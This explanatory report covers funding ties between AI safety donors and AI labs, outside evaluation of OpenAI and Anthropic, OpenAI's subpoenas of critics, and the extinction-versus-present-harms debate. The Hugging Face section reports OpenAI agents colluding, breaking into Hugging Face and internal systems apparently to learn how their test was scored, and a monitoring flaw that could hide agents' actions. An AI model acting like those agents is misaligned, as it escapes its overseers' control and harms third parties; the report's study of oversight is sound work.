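Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and got a seat on its board. In 2021 several of the network's main donors helped finance Anthropic, whose president is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. These ties are well documented, but there is little direct evidence that they have changed who gets grants or what grantees say. The newest safeguards deal mainly with future investments and company gifts, and do little about shares that donors already own.

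### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI was a young nonprofit when it asked Open Philanthropy to fund safety research. Open Philanthropy made a larger offer of $10 million a year for three years towards OpenAI's general costs. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would also join OpenAI's board and oversee safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

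Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the partnership with OpenAI mattered more to the funder than the research its money would pay for. Open Philanthropy thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. A partnership could also make safety research more respectable and create jobs for people who wanted to do it. But the money helped OpenAI build more capable AI too. It made up almost a quarter of the roughly $130 million that OpenAI says it received in donations as a nonprofit.

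Karnofsky lived in the same house as two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Both researchers also advised Open Philanthropy on technical questions. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind best fitted its criteria for a partner, so people who worked for OpenAI may have helped to assess it.

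Open Philanthropy disclosed all this itself, which allowed outsiders to object. In August 2017 it generally stopped publishing such disclosures and removed most of the old ones from its website. Staff still had to report their relationships internally, but a conflict of interest did not automatically exclude them from a decision.

Karnofsky later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the seat was meant to help with OpenAI's governance at a crucial early time. In the same interview, quoted in *What did AI safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs*, he acknowledged that some people think OpenAI has been bad for the world. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, while he was a director, but the board's discussions are not public, so it is hard to tell how much he achieved there.

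### The dismissal of Sam Altman

Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife and brother-in-law co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner joined the board a few months later. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and then at CSET, the Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded. Another director, Tasha McCauley, had been on the board of Effective Ventures' British arm.

On 17 November 2023, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo dismissed Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. Sutskever co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence. D'Angelo was also a director of Asana, Dustin Moskovitz's company. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever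 lost their board seats.

The directors' stated reasons for dismissing Altman were mostly about honesty. Many people saw the dismissal as an attempt by effective altruists to slow AI down, which the directors' backgrounds make plausible. Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's venture fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about safety procedures. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. Toner was defending her decision and the law firm was working for OpenAI, but both gave distrust as the main reason. They disagree more about safety, since Toner also complained that the board couldn't rely on what Altman told it about safety.

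During the crisis, Dario Amodei turned down a proposal to merge Anthropic with OpenAI, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic's Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). The proposal counts against the view that the directors' ties were irrelevant, because a merger could have put OpenAI under people close to Open Philanthropy's co-founder. But Amodei refused, and Open Philanthropy no longer had a vote on OpenAI's board.

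OpenAI's employees had their own financial interest in Altman's return. Many were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Some may have trusted Altman more than the board. Even so, the directors had the legal power to dismiss him but could not keep him out when staff and investors who stood to lose a lot of money opposed them.

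### Early shares in Anthropic

Anthropic raised its first $124 million in May 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the other investors included Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, now called Macroscopic. The people or organisations behind four of today's main funders (Coefficient, SFF, Macroscopic and Schmidt Sciences) were early investors in Anthropic. Together, the four account for almost two-thirds of the money that Manifund expects AI safety to receive in 2026.

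| Investor | Early investment | What happened to the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | Led the 2021 round; his own contribution is unclear | Present holding unclear |
| Dustin Moskovitz | Part of the 2021 round | Moved to a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025 |
| Macroscopic | Part of the 2021 round | Present holding unclear |
| Eric Schmidt | Part of the 2021 round | Present holding unclear |
| FTX | $500 million in 2022 | Bankruptcy estate sold them in 2024 for about $1.3 billion |

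An Abu Dhabi state investor, the trading firm Jane Street and others bought FTX's stake in Anthropic, so it no longer gives anyone in the network a financial interest in the company. The money went towards repaying FTX's creditors.

Cari Tuna said in Forbes India's *Change agents* that she and Moskovitz moved their Anthropic shares so that any significant return would go back into philanthropy, and to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". She also said neither they nor their foundation owned any of OpenAI. The magazine valued the Anthropic stake at about $500 million in mid-November 2025, roughly 2% of the couple's remaining fortune and their foundation's assets combined.

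The stake may now be worth much more. Anthropic's valuation rose from $183 billion in September 2025 to $350 billion that November, and to about $1.5 trillion when it listed a year later. If the vehicle has sold nothing, its shares could have been worth up to $2 billion at the listing, or $4 billion if the magazine used the September valuation. New shares issued since then would lower the true figure. The stake was too small to matter much in 2025, but it could now be worth as much as two years of Coefficient's giving at its 2026 rate.

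If the vehicle works as Tuna describes, the couple can no longer profit personally from the shares they transferred to it. But if Anthropic's shares rise in value, the couple will have more money to give away, and so more influence over the field.

Tallinn has not made an equivalent public commitment about his Anthropic shares. His five-year pledge in 2020 set a minimum for his annual donations, but tied it to the price of the cryptocurrency ether. He may well intend to give the shares away, since he already gives tens of millions of dollars a year.

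Public debate about these donors focuses on Anthropic, but Moskovitz's fortune began with shares in Facebook, now Meta, which also develops advanced AI and opposed SB 1047. If he still owns Meta shares, he has a reason to dislike rules that hurt the company, the opposite of the interest critics usually attribute to him.

### Family, trustees and staff

Karnofsky, who is Dario Amodei's brother-in-law, stepped back from leading Open Philanthropy in 2023 and has worked for Amodei at Anthropic since early 2025. Daniela Amodei owns about 241.4 million Anthropic shares, according to Mint's *Meet the five Anthropic co-founders who own more shares than CEO*. They were worth $20 billion at the offer price, about twice the assets of Good Ventures. If she honours the founders' pledge to give away 80%, she will keep roughly $4 billion.

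Wikipedia's *Coefficient Giving* lists Karnofsky as a member of Coefficient's board, though this is weak evidence because the list may be out of date. If he is still a member, an Anthropic employee with a very large family financial interest in the company helps govern the field's largest grantmaker, and it matters a great deal whether he takes part in its decisions about AI.

People from the network have also helped to govern Anthropic. The company set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees choose some of the company's directors and cannot own its shares. The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, Jason Matheny of RAND, Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell. Matheny soon left to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work, and Christiano left to join the US government's AI safety institute.

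Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on thezvi, that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he says looks like a body for good corporate governance with little focus on AI safety. The founders also control a special share with 50.1% of the votes on important matters, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. This lets them give away most of their wealth and still run the company.

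Staff who change jobs create many more ties. Evan Hubinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) before he joined Anthropic. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote influential reports on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025. Michael Belinsky, who ran the AI safety programme at Schmidt Sciences, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, according to Manifund. Others move between companies. Jan Leike led OpenAI's superintelligence research with Sutskever before joining Anthropic. Coefficient Giving counts it as a success that former MATS participants make up a meaningful part of the safety staff at some of the largest companies.

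Moves between safety organisations and AI companies have benefits. Companies need people who know how to make their models safer, and researchers who have worked inside a company understand its problems better. But these moves also give people outside the companies a reason to soften their criticism. A researcher who hopes to work at Anthropic, for example, may hesitate to publish a harsh criticism of it, even if nobody asks her to hold back.

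There is firmer evidence that shares can discourage criticism by former employees. OpenAI used to tell departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise not to disparage the company. It dropped the threat in May 2024, after the terms became public. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused to sign, believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. His refusal was unusual enough to make news, which suggests that the terms led many others to sign.

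### Company money in the field

Money from AI companies reaches safety groups through the companies' staff and foundations, and through joint funds. Some Anthropic employees could afford large gifts well before the company listed. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

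Coefficient wants to advise donors like these. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it and the OpenAI Foundation to be the two main channels for the new AI wealth. In October 2026 Coefficient appointed a managing director to expand its advice to major philanthropists. It therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic's owners, whether or not it owns shares itself. If one of its grantees embarrassed Anthropic, some of those donors might take their money elsewhere. Many of them probably want Anthropic to face tough scrutiny, but Coefficient cannot be sure which ones.

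The OpenAI Foundation has a closer tie to OpenAI. Its wealth is mostly OpenAI shares, and Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs its work on AI resilience. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, almost all the company's directors, including Altman, also sat on the foundation's board. A group that wants the foundation's money to investigate OpenAI must therefore ask people who helped to build the company. Manifund's notes cite a report that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million across its programmes by late September 2026.

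In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the AI Safety Fund through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund had more than $10 million from the companies and from donors including Tallinn and Schmidt. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, ran it at first, which gave the companies some distance from the grants. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum now manages the fund directly. The fund has had no new grantees since December 2025, and Manifund thinks it is winding down.

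Other companies have begun to contribute. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for advanced AI, promised British researchers five years of computing, which it valued at $250 million. Mercor, which sells training data to AI companies, committed $5 million to safety research in September 2026. Google DeepMind joined Schmidt Sciences and others in offering up to $10 million for research on how groups of AI agents behave.

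Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is coming to depend on the companies' share prices. Her example is Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's request. Coefficient funded Redwood mainly from an older fortune, so this investigation did not depend on a stock market listing. Her argument will apply much better to groups that use gifts from Anthropic's staff to expand.

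### How shares could distort a funder's judgement

A funder with Anthropic shares might treat Anthropic leniently, for instance by turning down a group that wanted to investigate it, or might support rules that hurt Anthropic's rivals. If a law required every developer to pay for audits that Anthropic already carried out, Anthropic's costs would hardly change, while a smaller competitor might have to delay its next model. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) notes that some people in Silicon Valley already see Amodei as a "doomer" who wants to slow AI and shut out competitors.

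Critics can make almost any decision look corrupt, because they can say that a grantee supporting a strict law is attacking Anthropic's rivals and that one supporting a mild law is protecting Anthropic. These accusations are useful only if critics say in advance what they would expect to find.

To test whether grantees are lenient towards Anthropic, one could compare how strongly they criticised similar failures there and at a company the funder has no stake in. One could also check whether critics of Anthropic lost grants as the funder's stake grew. Rejected proposals would be the best evidence, because they would show investigations that never happened, but funders rarely publish them. Grantees' public statements are easier to study, but a grantee may criticise Anthropic less because she sincerely thinks it is the most careful company.

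Tallinn's giving is evidence against the charge of leniency. He has funded both MIRI and ControlAI, which want governments to stop the development of superintelligence. If they succeeded, Anthropic would probably lose much of its value. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's listing documents to mean that its core plan is to have AI speed up its own improvement, and that the company will otherwise lose to its rivals. Tallinn would be unlikely to fund campaigns to outlaw that plan if his main aim were to protect his Anthropic shares.

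Moskovitz's record is harder to interpret. Coefficient's largest recent AI grants, to Resolution and Redwood, support technical research, which AI companies generally welcome. But a funder with no shares in Anthropic could easily make the same choice, because researchers who can reduce the danger from AI are worth funding.

An attempt to hurt Anthropic's rivals should show in the details of proposed rules. A size threshold might be set just above Anthropic's size, or an exemption might fit only its products. A funder might also change its view of a law soon after buying or selling shares. A law that helped Anthropic would not be enough evidence of such an attempt, since careful companies ought to benefit from a good safety law.

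The case of SB 1047 is some evidence against the idea that the network was simply lobbying for Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had given millions to the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, and Moskovitz had not yet moved his Anthropic shares. Yet the sponsors backed a stricter bill than Anthropic wanted. This is only one bill, though, and Moskovitz's stake was worth far less in 2024 than it may be now.

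### The safeguards and their gaps

Coefficient's main rule, announced in October 2026, is that when it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default give the shares directly to the Against Malaria Foundation, which pays for mosquito nets. The rule is meant to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy "credibly independent", according to Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026). Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027.

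Directing the money from the shares to a malaria charity is a better safeguard than moving the shares into a philanthropic vehicle, because the charity has no part in AI policy. Coefficient keeps at most a slight financial interest, since it has supported the charity for 15 years and could give it less if the shares do well, then spend the savings elsewhere.

The rule leaves several kinds of holding uncovered:

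- **Older shares.** It applies to future equity, so it does not reach the Anthropic stake that Moskovitz bought in 2021.
- **Exceptions.** Coefficient has promised to give shares away "by default", which lets it keep some.
- **Personal holdings.** Moskovitz, Tuna, Coefficient's staff and their families may own AI shares outside Coefficient and Good Ventures.
- **Other donors.** Coefficient recommends grants to a wide range of donors and uses donor-advised funds, as Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* explains. Those donors may own AI shares.
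- **Donated shares.** The rule covers shares that Coefficient gets by investing. An Anthropic employee who gives shares to a fund that Coefficient advises is a different case.

Coefficient Giving says it has separate rules for its own staff, who must disclose any gift worth over $50 that they can't politely refuse and get approval before accepting any outside payment. These are sensible rules against small favours, but limiting gifts doesn't address the larger conflicts, which come from the wealth of donors and relatives.

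The Astralis Foundation accepts no money from major AI companies or their employees, or from governments or political parties active in AI policy. This means it does not have to please Anthropic's staff in order to grow, but the policy is expensive because those staff may soon be the field's richest new donors.

Astralis's rule, as Manifund describes it, is about where a donor works, so an outside investor with a billion dollars of Anthropic shares could still give, and perhaps a former Anthropic employee could too. Because no donor dominates Astralis's pool, one donor's shares should matter less than they would at SFF. But if most of the donors invest in technology, their shares could rise and fall together.

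Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, many people will own its shares through ordinary investment funds without thinking about it. A ban on all holdings would be hard to follow and would exclude people with nothing important at stake. Funders could instead publish the large AI holdings of their main donors, directors and senior grant staff, and say who withdrew from which decisions. Open Philanthropy disclosed much of this kind of information in 2017, when it had far less money to give and Anthropic did not exist.

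## Testing companies that control the access

Outside evaluators need an AI company's permission to examine its unreleased models and internal records, so the company has a say in what the public learns. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it chose the dates they could cover and could remove confidential information from their report. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised outsiders much closer access, and so far Anthropic has done more to keep that promise.

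### How an outside evaluation works

METR's test of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 is a fairly typical example. An evaluation of this kind goes roughly like this:

1. The company invites an evaluator or accepts an offer from one. It can pick a group that it expects to be gentle, or nobody at all.
2. The two sides agree on the questions, the models and the dates. The company can refuse to include an awkward subject.
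3. The company grants access. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) lists remote use of two versions, one of them without guardrails, and the model's raw chain of thought, the text it writes while working through a problem. METR also had OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire, but it had to take those largely on trust.
4. Somebody pays. Donors may cover the evaluator's salaries while the company provides free use of its models. If the company pays the salaries too, it can decline to hire the same evaluator again.
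5. The evaluator signs a non-disclosure agreement, a contract not to reveal the company's secrets.
6. The company reads the draft. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.
7. The evaluator publishes a full report, a summary or nothing.

The company's strongest control is the right to approve the text, because this lets it suppress any finding, however good the evaluator's access was. A right to remove secrets is less harmful if the evaluator can tell readers that something important is missing. METR therefore puts a statement about redactions at the top of some reports, including its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

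Confidential access can also give an evaluator better evidence. When METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report, Anthropic showed it five passages missing from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Readers could not check this evidence, but METR tried to mark the conclusions that relied on it.

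### Who pays the evaluators

The four best-known evaluators and research groups protect their independence in different ways. In the METR and Redwood report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they took no payment from OpenAI and that this is standard policy.

| Group | Main funding | Support from AI companies | Stated protection |
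|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations, including about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a pool of large donors, in 2024 | Free use of models | No payment for independent assessments; reports describe their own limits |
| Redwood Research | Mainly Coefficient Giving | Shared free use of OpenAI's models in the Hugging Face investigation | No payment for that investigation |
| Apollo Research | Early money from Open Philanthropy; also offers a monitoring product, Watcher | Access to models and data | The right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work at OpenAI |
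| FAR.AI | Over $30 million committed in 2025, mostly by Coefficient | Indirect, through the industry-backed AI Safety Fund | Having several funders |

News reports give two figures for Redwood's funding from Coefficient, which refer to separate grants. The $36 million that Stan mentions is a grant from November 2025, which Redwood already had when it investigated OpenAI. The other figure, more than $70 million, is a two-year award that Coefficient announced in 2026. The two total more than $106 million, unless the newer figure includes unpaid money from the first grant.

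FAR.AI's funding is less varied than its list of supporters suggests. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters and says that diversified funding helps the group stay independent. But Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026), a copy of an entry in Coefficient's grant records, lists a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient in September 2025. If FAR.AI counted that whole grant, Coefficient supplied up to 96% of the total. FAR.AI's grants to other researchers also come from a $12 million Open Philanthropy award, described in *Funding groundbreaking research in AI safety*.

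Relying on Coefficient protects these groups from financial pressure by OpenAI, but it protects them less from suspicion of favouring Anthropic, in which Coefficient's main donor was an early investor. Apollo has a different problem, because it would be evaluating its own customer if an AI company bought Watcher.

### The Hugging Face investigation

OpenAI agreed to the investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after disclosing the break-in. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They ended up spending six because OpenAI invited them back twice to look at more data. They published their report on 26 August.

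OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their raw reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged. The investigators could ask for more data, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They concluded that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been in contact, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how their test was scored.

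The full report, published by METR (2026), is frank about what the investigators could not examine:

- They could not run the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and locked its own researchers out as well.
- They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data.
- They could not study events before 26 June or after 13 July. OpenAI had publicly described related misbehaviour in training since May, and agents went on to compromise more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
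- They could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour or whether the planned fixes would work.

OpenAI justified the dates by saying that a model had first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems on 26 June, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Those dates make sense for a study of one attack, but a study limited to them can't show whether the attack was part of a pattern. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general claimed that the incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The investigation can neither support nor refute that claim.

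According to The Decoder, METR had already said that a fuller investigation, which could take weeks or months, would try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's remedies dealt with the causes. The six-day investigation established much of what the agents did, but not why they had become prone to it.

The investigators also depended on OpenAI to analyse the evidence. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to go through, so the investigators used free credits worth about $400,000 to have agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. The credits paid for the analysis, not salaries, so they gave the investigators little financial reason to favour OpenAI. A bigger worry is that GPT-5.6 Sol also ran roughly 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found several errors in its analysis. They noticed no case where it had misled them on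 purpose, but could not rule this out.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. It removed some details of how the main model was trained and used. After OpenAI commented on the report, the investigators changed its emphasis and tone in places. They say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. The published report was still very embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some evidence that the company did not use its powers to hide the main findings.

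The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* objects to the investigators' ties. Cotra used to work at Coefficient and is married to Paul Christiano, who founded the research centre that METR grew out of and once shared a house with Dario Amodei. Wijk worked at the Future of Humanity Institute. A report on Anthropic's main rival should disclose these ties, but they cannot explain the central facts, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and OpenAI had admitted its part before the investigation began.

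### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. These "embedded" evaluators would work in the company's offices for weeks or months and could follow a model through its training. At the end of the month both companies signed a voluntary White House accord and agreed to work with independent evaluators or auditors.

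OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood examined the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. They had access to internal code and some technical staff, though OpenAI had someone accompany them on site. They found several new weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

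An evaluator who only sends questions to a finished model would have been unlikely to find such flaws. But the public saw only a broad summary of the 61-page report, and the evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, is much more open. Six METR staff have Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same internal access as the company's own risk assessment teams. They have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports and can require only narrow redactions, which METR may criticise publicly without revealing what they cover. Earlier in the negotiations, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

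Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compares the scheme to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, which cannot choose its examiners or send them away, Anthropic chose METR, and no law stops it from ending the arrangement.

Anthropic's other main evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has closer commercial ties to it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should be financially independent of the company they assess and should not own shares in it. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluations and runs a joint business group with it. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic, but it still has an incentive to keep Anthropic's business. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*,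 a group of evaluators had argued against this kind of tie in an open letter.

OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Anthropic invested in one of them, Goodfire, in 2025. The table shows what each evaluator is doing at the two companies.

| Company | Evaluator | Task | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | METR | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six staff; no veto on publication |
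| Anthropic | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish |
| Anthropic | Faculty, Accenture's AI business | Model tests and attempts to break safeguards | Anthropic pays |
| OpenAI | Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine human control | Six staff for four months |
| OpenAI | METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
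| OpenAI | Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
| OpenAI | Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish |

The terms at OpenAI fall short of Altman's promise. According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any serious conversation. OpenAI told the American broadcaster NPR that it expects to deepen these assessments, which have no standards yet, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

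Apollo has some useful protections in its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering. That promise will be hard to enforce, because Apollo may not know that a damaging document exists.

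Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this. He also notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House accord without mentioning Altman's stronger promise, and fears the company is backing away from that promise. The programme's terms may change after its first few months, but OpenAI has not set a date for employee-like access.

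Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing the messages. But Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Such fear could limit an evaluation whatever the contract allows.

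METR works inside both companies, which gives it some bargaining power. A company that expelled METR would have to explain why its main competitor had not. But METR also has a reason to avoid conflict with either company if it wants to keep working inside both.

### Watchdogs without access

Some groups avoid relying on companies for access by using only public information. The Midas Project, a small nonprofit founded by Tyler Johnston, tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and compares the companies' promises with their behaviour. In June 2025, it and the Tech Oversight Project published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents and former employees' statements about how OpenAI is run.

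Its method works best when a company has made a specific written promise. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" ability in cybersecurity. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's safety framework required protections against a misaligned model at that level, and that OpenAI had not applied them. It said this broke California's SB 53, which obliges companies to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that the protections were needed only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and admitted that its wording was ambiguous.

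The Midas Project could make this case without asking OpenAI for anything, and OpenAI had no right to edit it. But the group could not test how autonomous the model was. An embedded evaluator might have been able to run that test, but might not have been able to publish the result.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Independence from a company's access does not protect a watchdog from its lawyers. In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas, legal demands for evidence, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it:

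- The Midas Project
- Encode
- the Future of Life Institute (FLI)
- the San Francisco Foundation
- Ekō, a campaign group
- Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology
- the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity

The subpoenas were part of OpenAI's defence against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who was trying to stop it from becoming a more conventional for-profit company. Lawyers in an American lawsuit can usually issue a subpoena without asking a judge first. If the recipient objects, the lawyers must then ask the court to enforce it.

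Nathan Calvin, Encode's lawyer, said a sheriff's deputy came to his house in August 2025 with a demand for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. Encode was then sponsoring SB 53. Johnston said OpenAI wanted to know about every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee that The Midas Project had spoken to about the company's restructuring.

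Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding such groups and whether they were working with Musk. This was a fair question for some of the recipients, such as FLI, which had received millions from Musk, although mostly years earlier. But messages about SB 53 had little to do with Musk's lawsuit, and OpenAI did not need a list of everyone a group had spoken to in order to find out who funded it. Even Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's work on its mission, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

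Calvin and Johnston denied that Musk was funding their groups. Encode objected and refused to hand over its private messages, and Calvin says OpenAI never replied. Much less is public about how the other cases ended. The subpoenas could harm small groups even without a court order, since they must pay for legal advice before they can safely refuse. Johnston said that insurers had refused to cover The Midas Project against lawsuits over what it publishes, and that one cited the subpoena as its reason.

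## Does attention to extinction crowd out present harms?

Critics of the AI safety network say fear of extinction draws concern, political attention and money away from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, surveillance and bad working conditions. Experiments have found no consistent sign that warnings about extinction make the public care less about these harms. There is less evidence about the effect on officials, and most of it dates from 2023. Foundations have promised more money for work on present harms, but the known sums are much smaller than those for AI safety.

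### The criticism

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). In March 2023 she and three researchers who had written an influential paper with her on the dangers of language models replied to the Future of Life Institute's (FLI) pause letter. Their statement, published by DAIR (2023), accuses FLI of "fearmongering and AI hype". It lists harms that the letter left out: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media is spreading, and a few people are gaining more power.

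Gebru also thinks warnings about superintelligence let companies escape blame. In a discussion published by Data & Society, she said people now ask what a superintelligent system will do, when they should ask what the people building it are doing.

*Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (Grunewald, 2023) collects similar statements. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, called the fear of extinction a "ghost story" that people were using to "hijack attention" from the problem regulators need to solve. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones diverts money and legislators' attention. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also warned that speculative predictions could crowd out nearer problems, so the argument has come from within the industry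 as well as from its opponents.

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, argue that AI safety research is too narrowly technical. They also object that companies were advertising their investment in it while cutting the teams that dealt with harms from existing products. They do not ask people to stop worrying about advanced AI, but they want a "sociotechnical" approach, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions that use it.

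These criticisms include claims about public concern, officials' time and funders' money. Any one could be true without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

### Public concern

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants between February and June 2024 (*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, 2025). They randomly divided people into four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines with short introductions, about either extinction, immediate harms or the benefits of AI, and the fourth read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the results.

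Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter. The table shows how reading about extinction changed the average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1: 3,000 Americans | Study 2: 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons | Study 3: 4,800 Americans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not measured | +0.25 |
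| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

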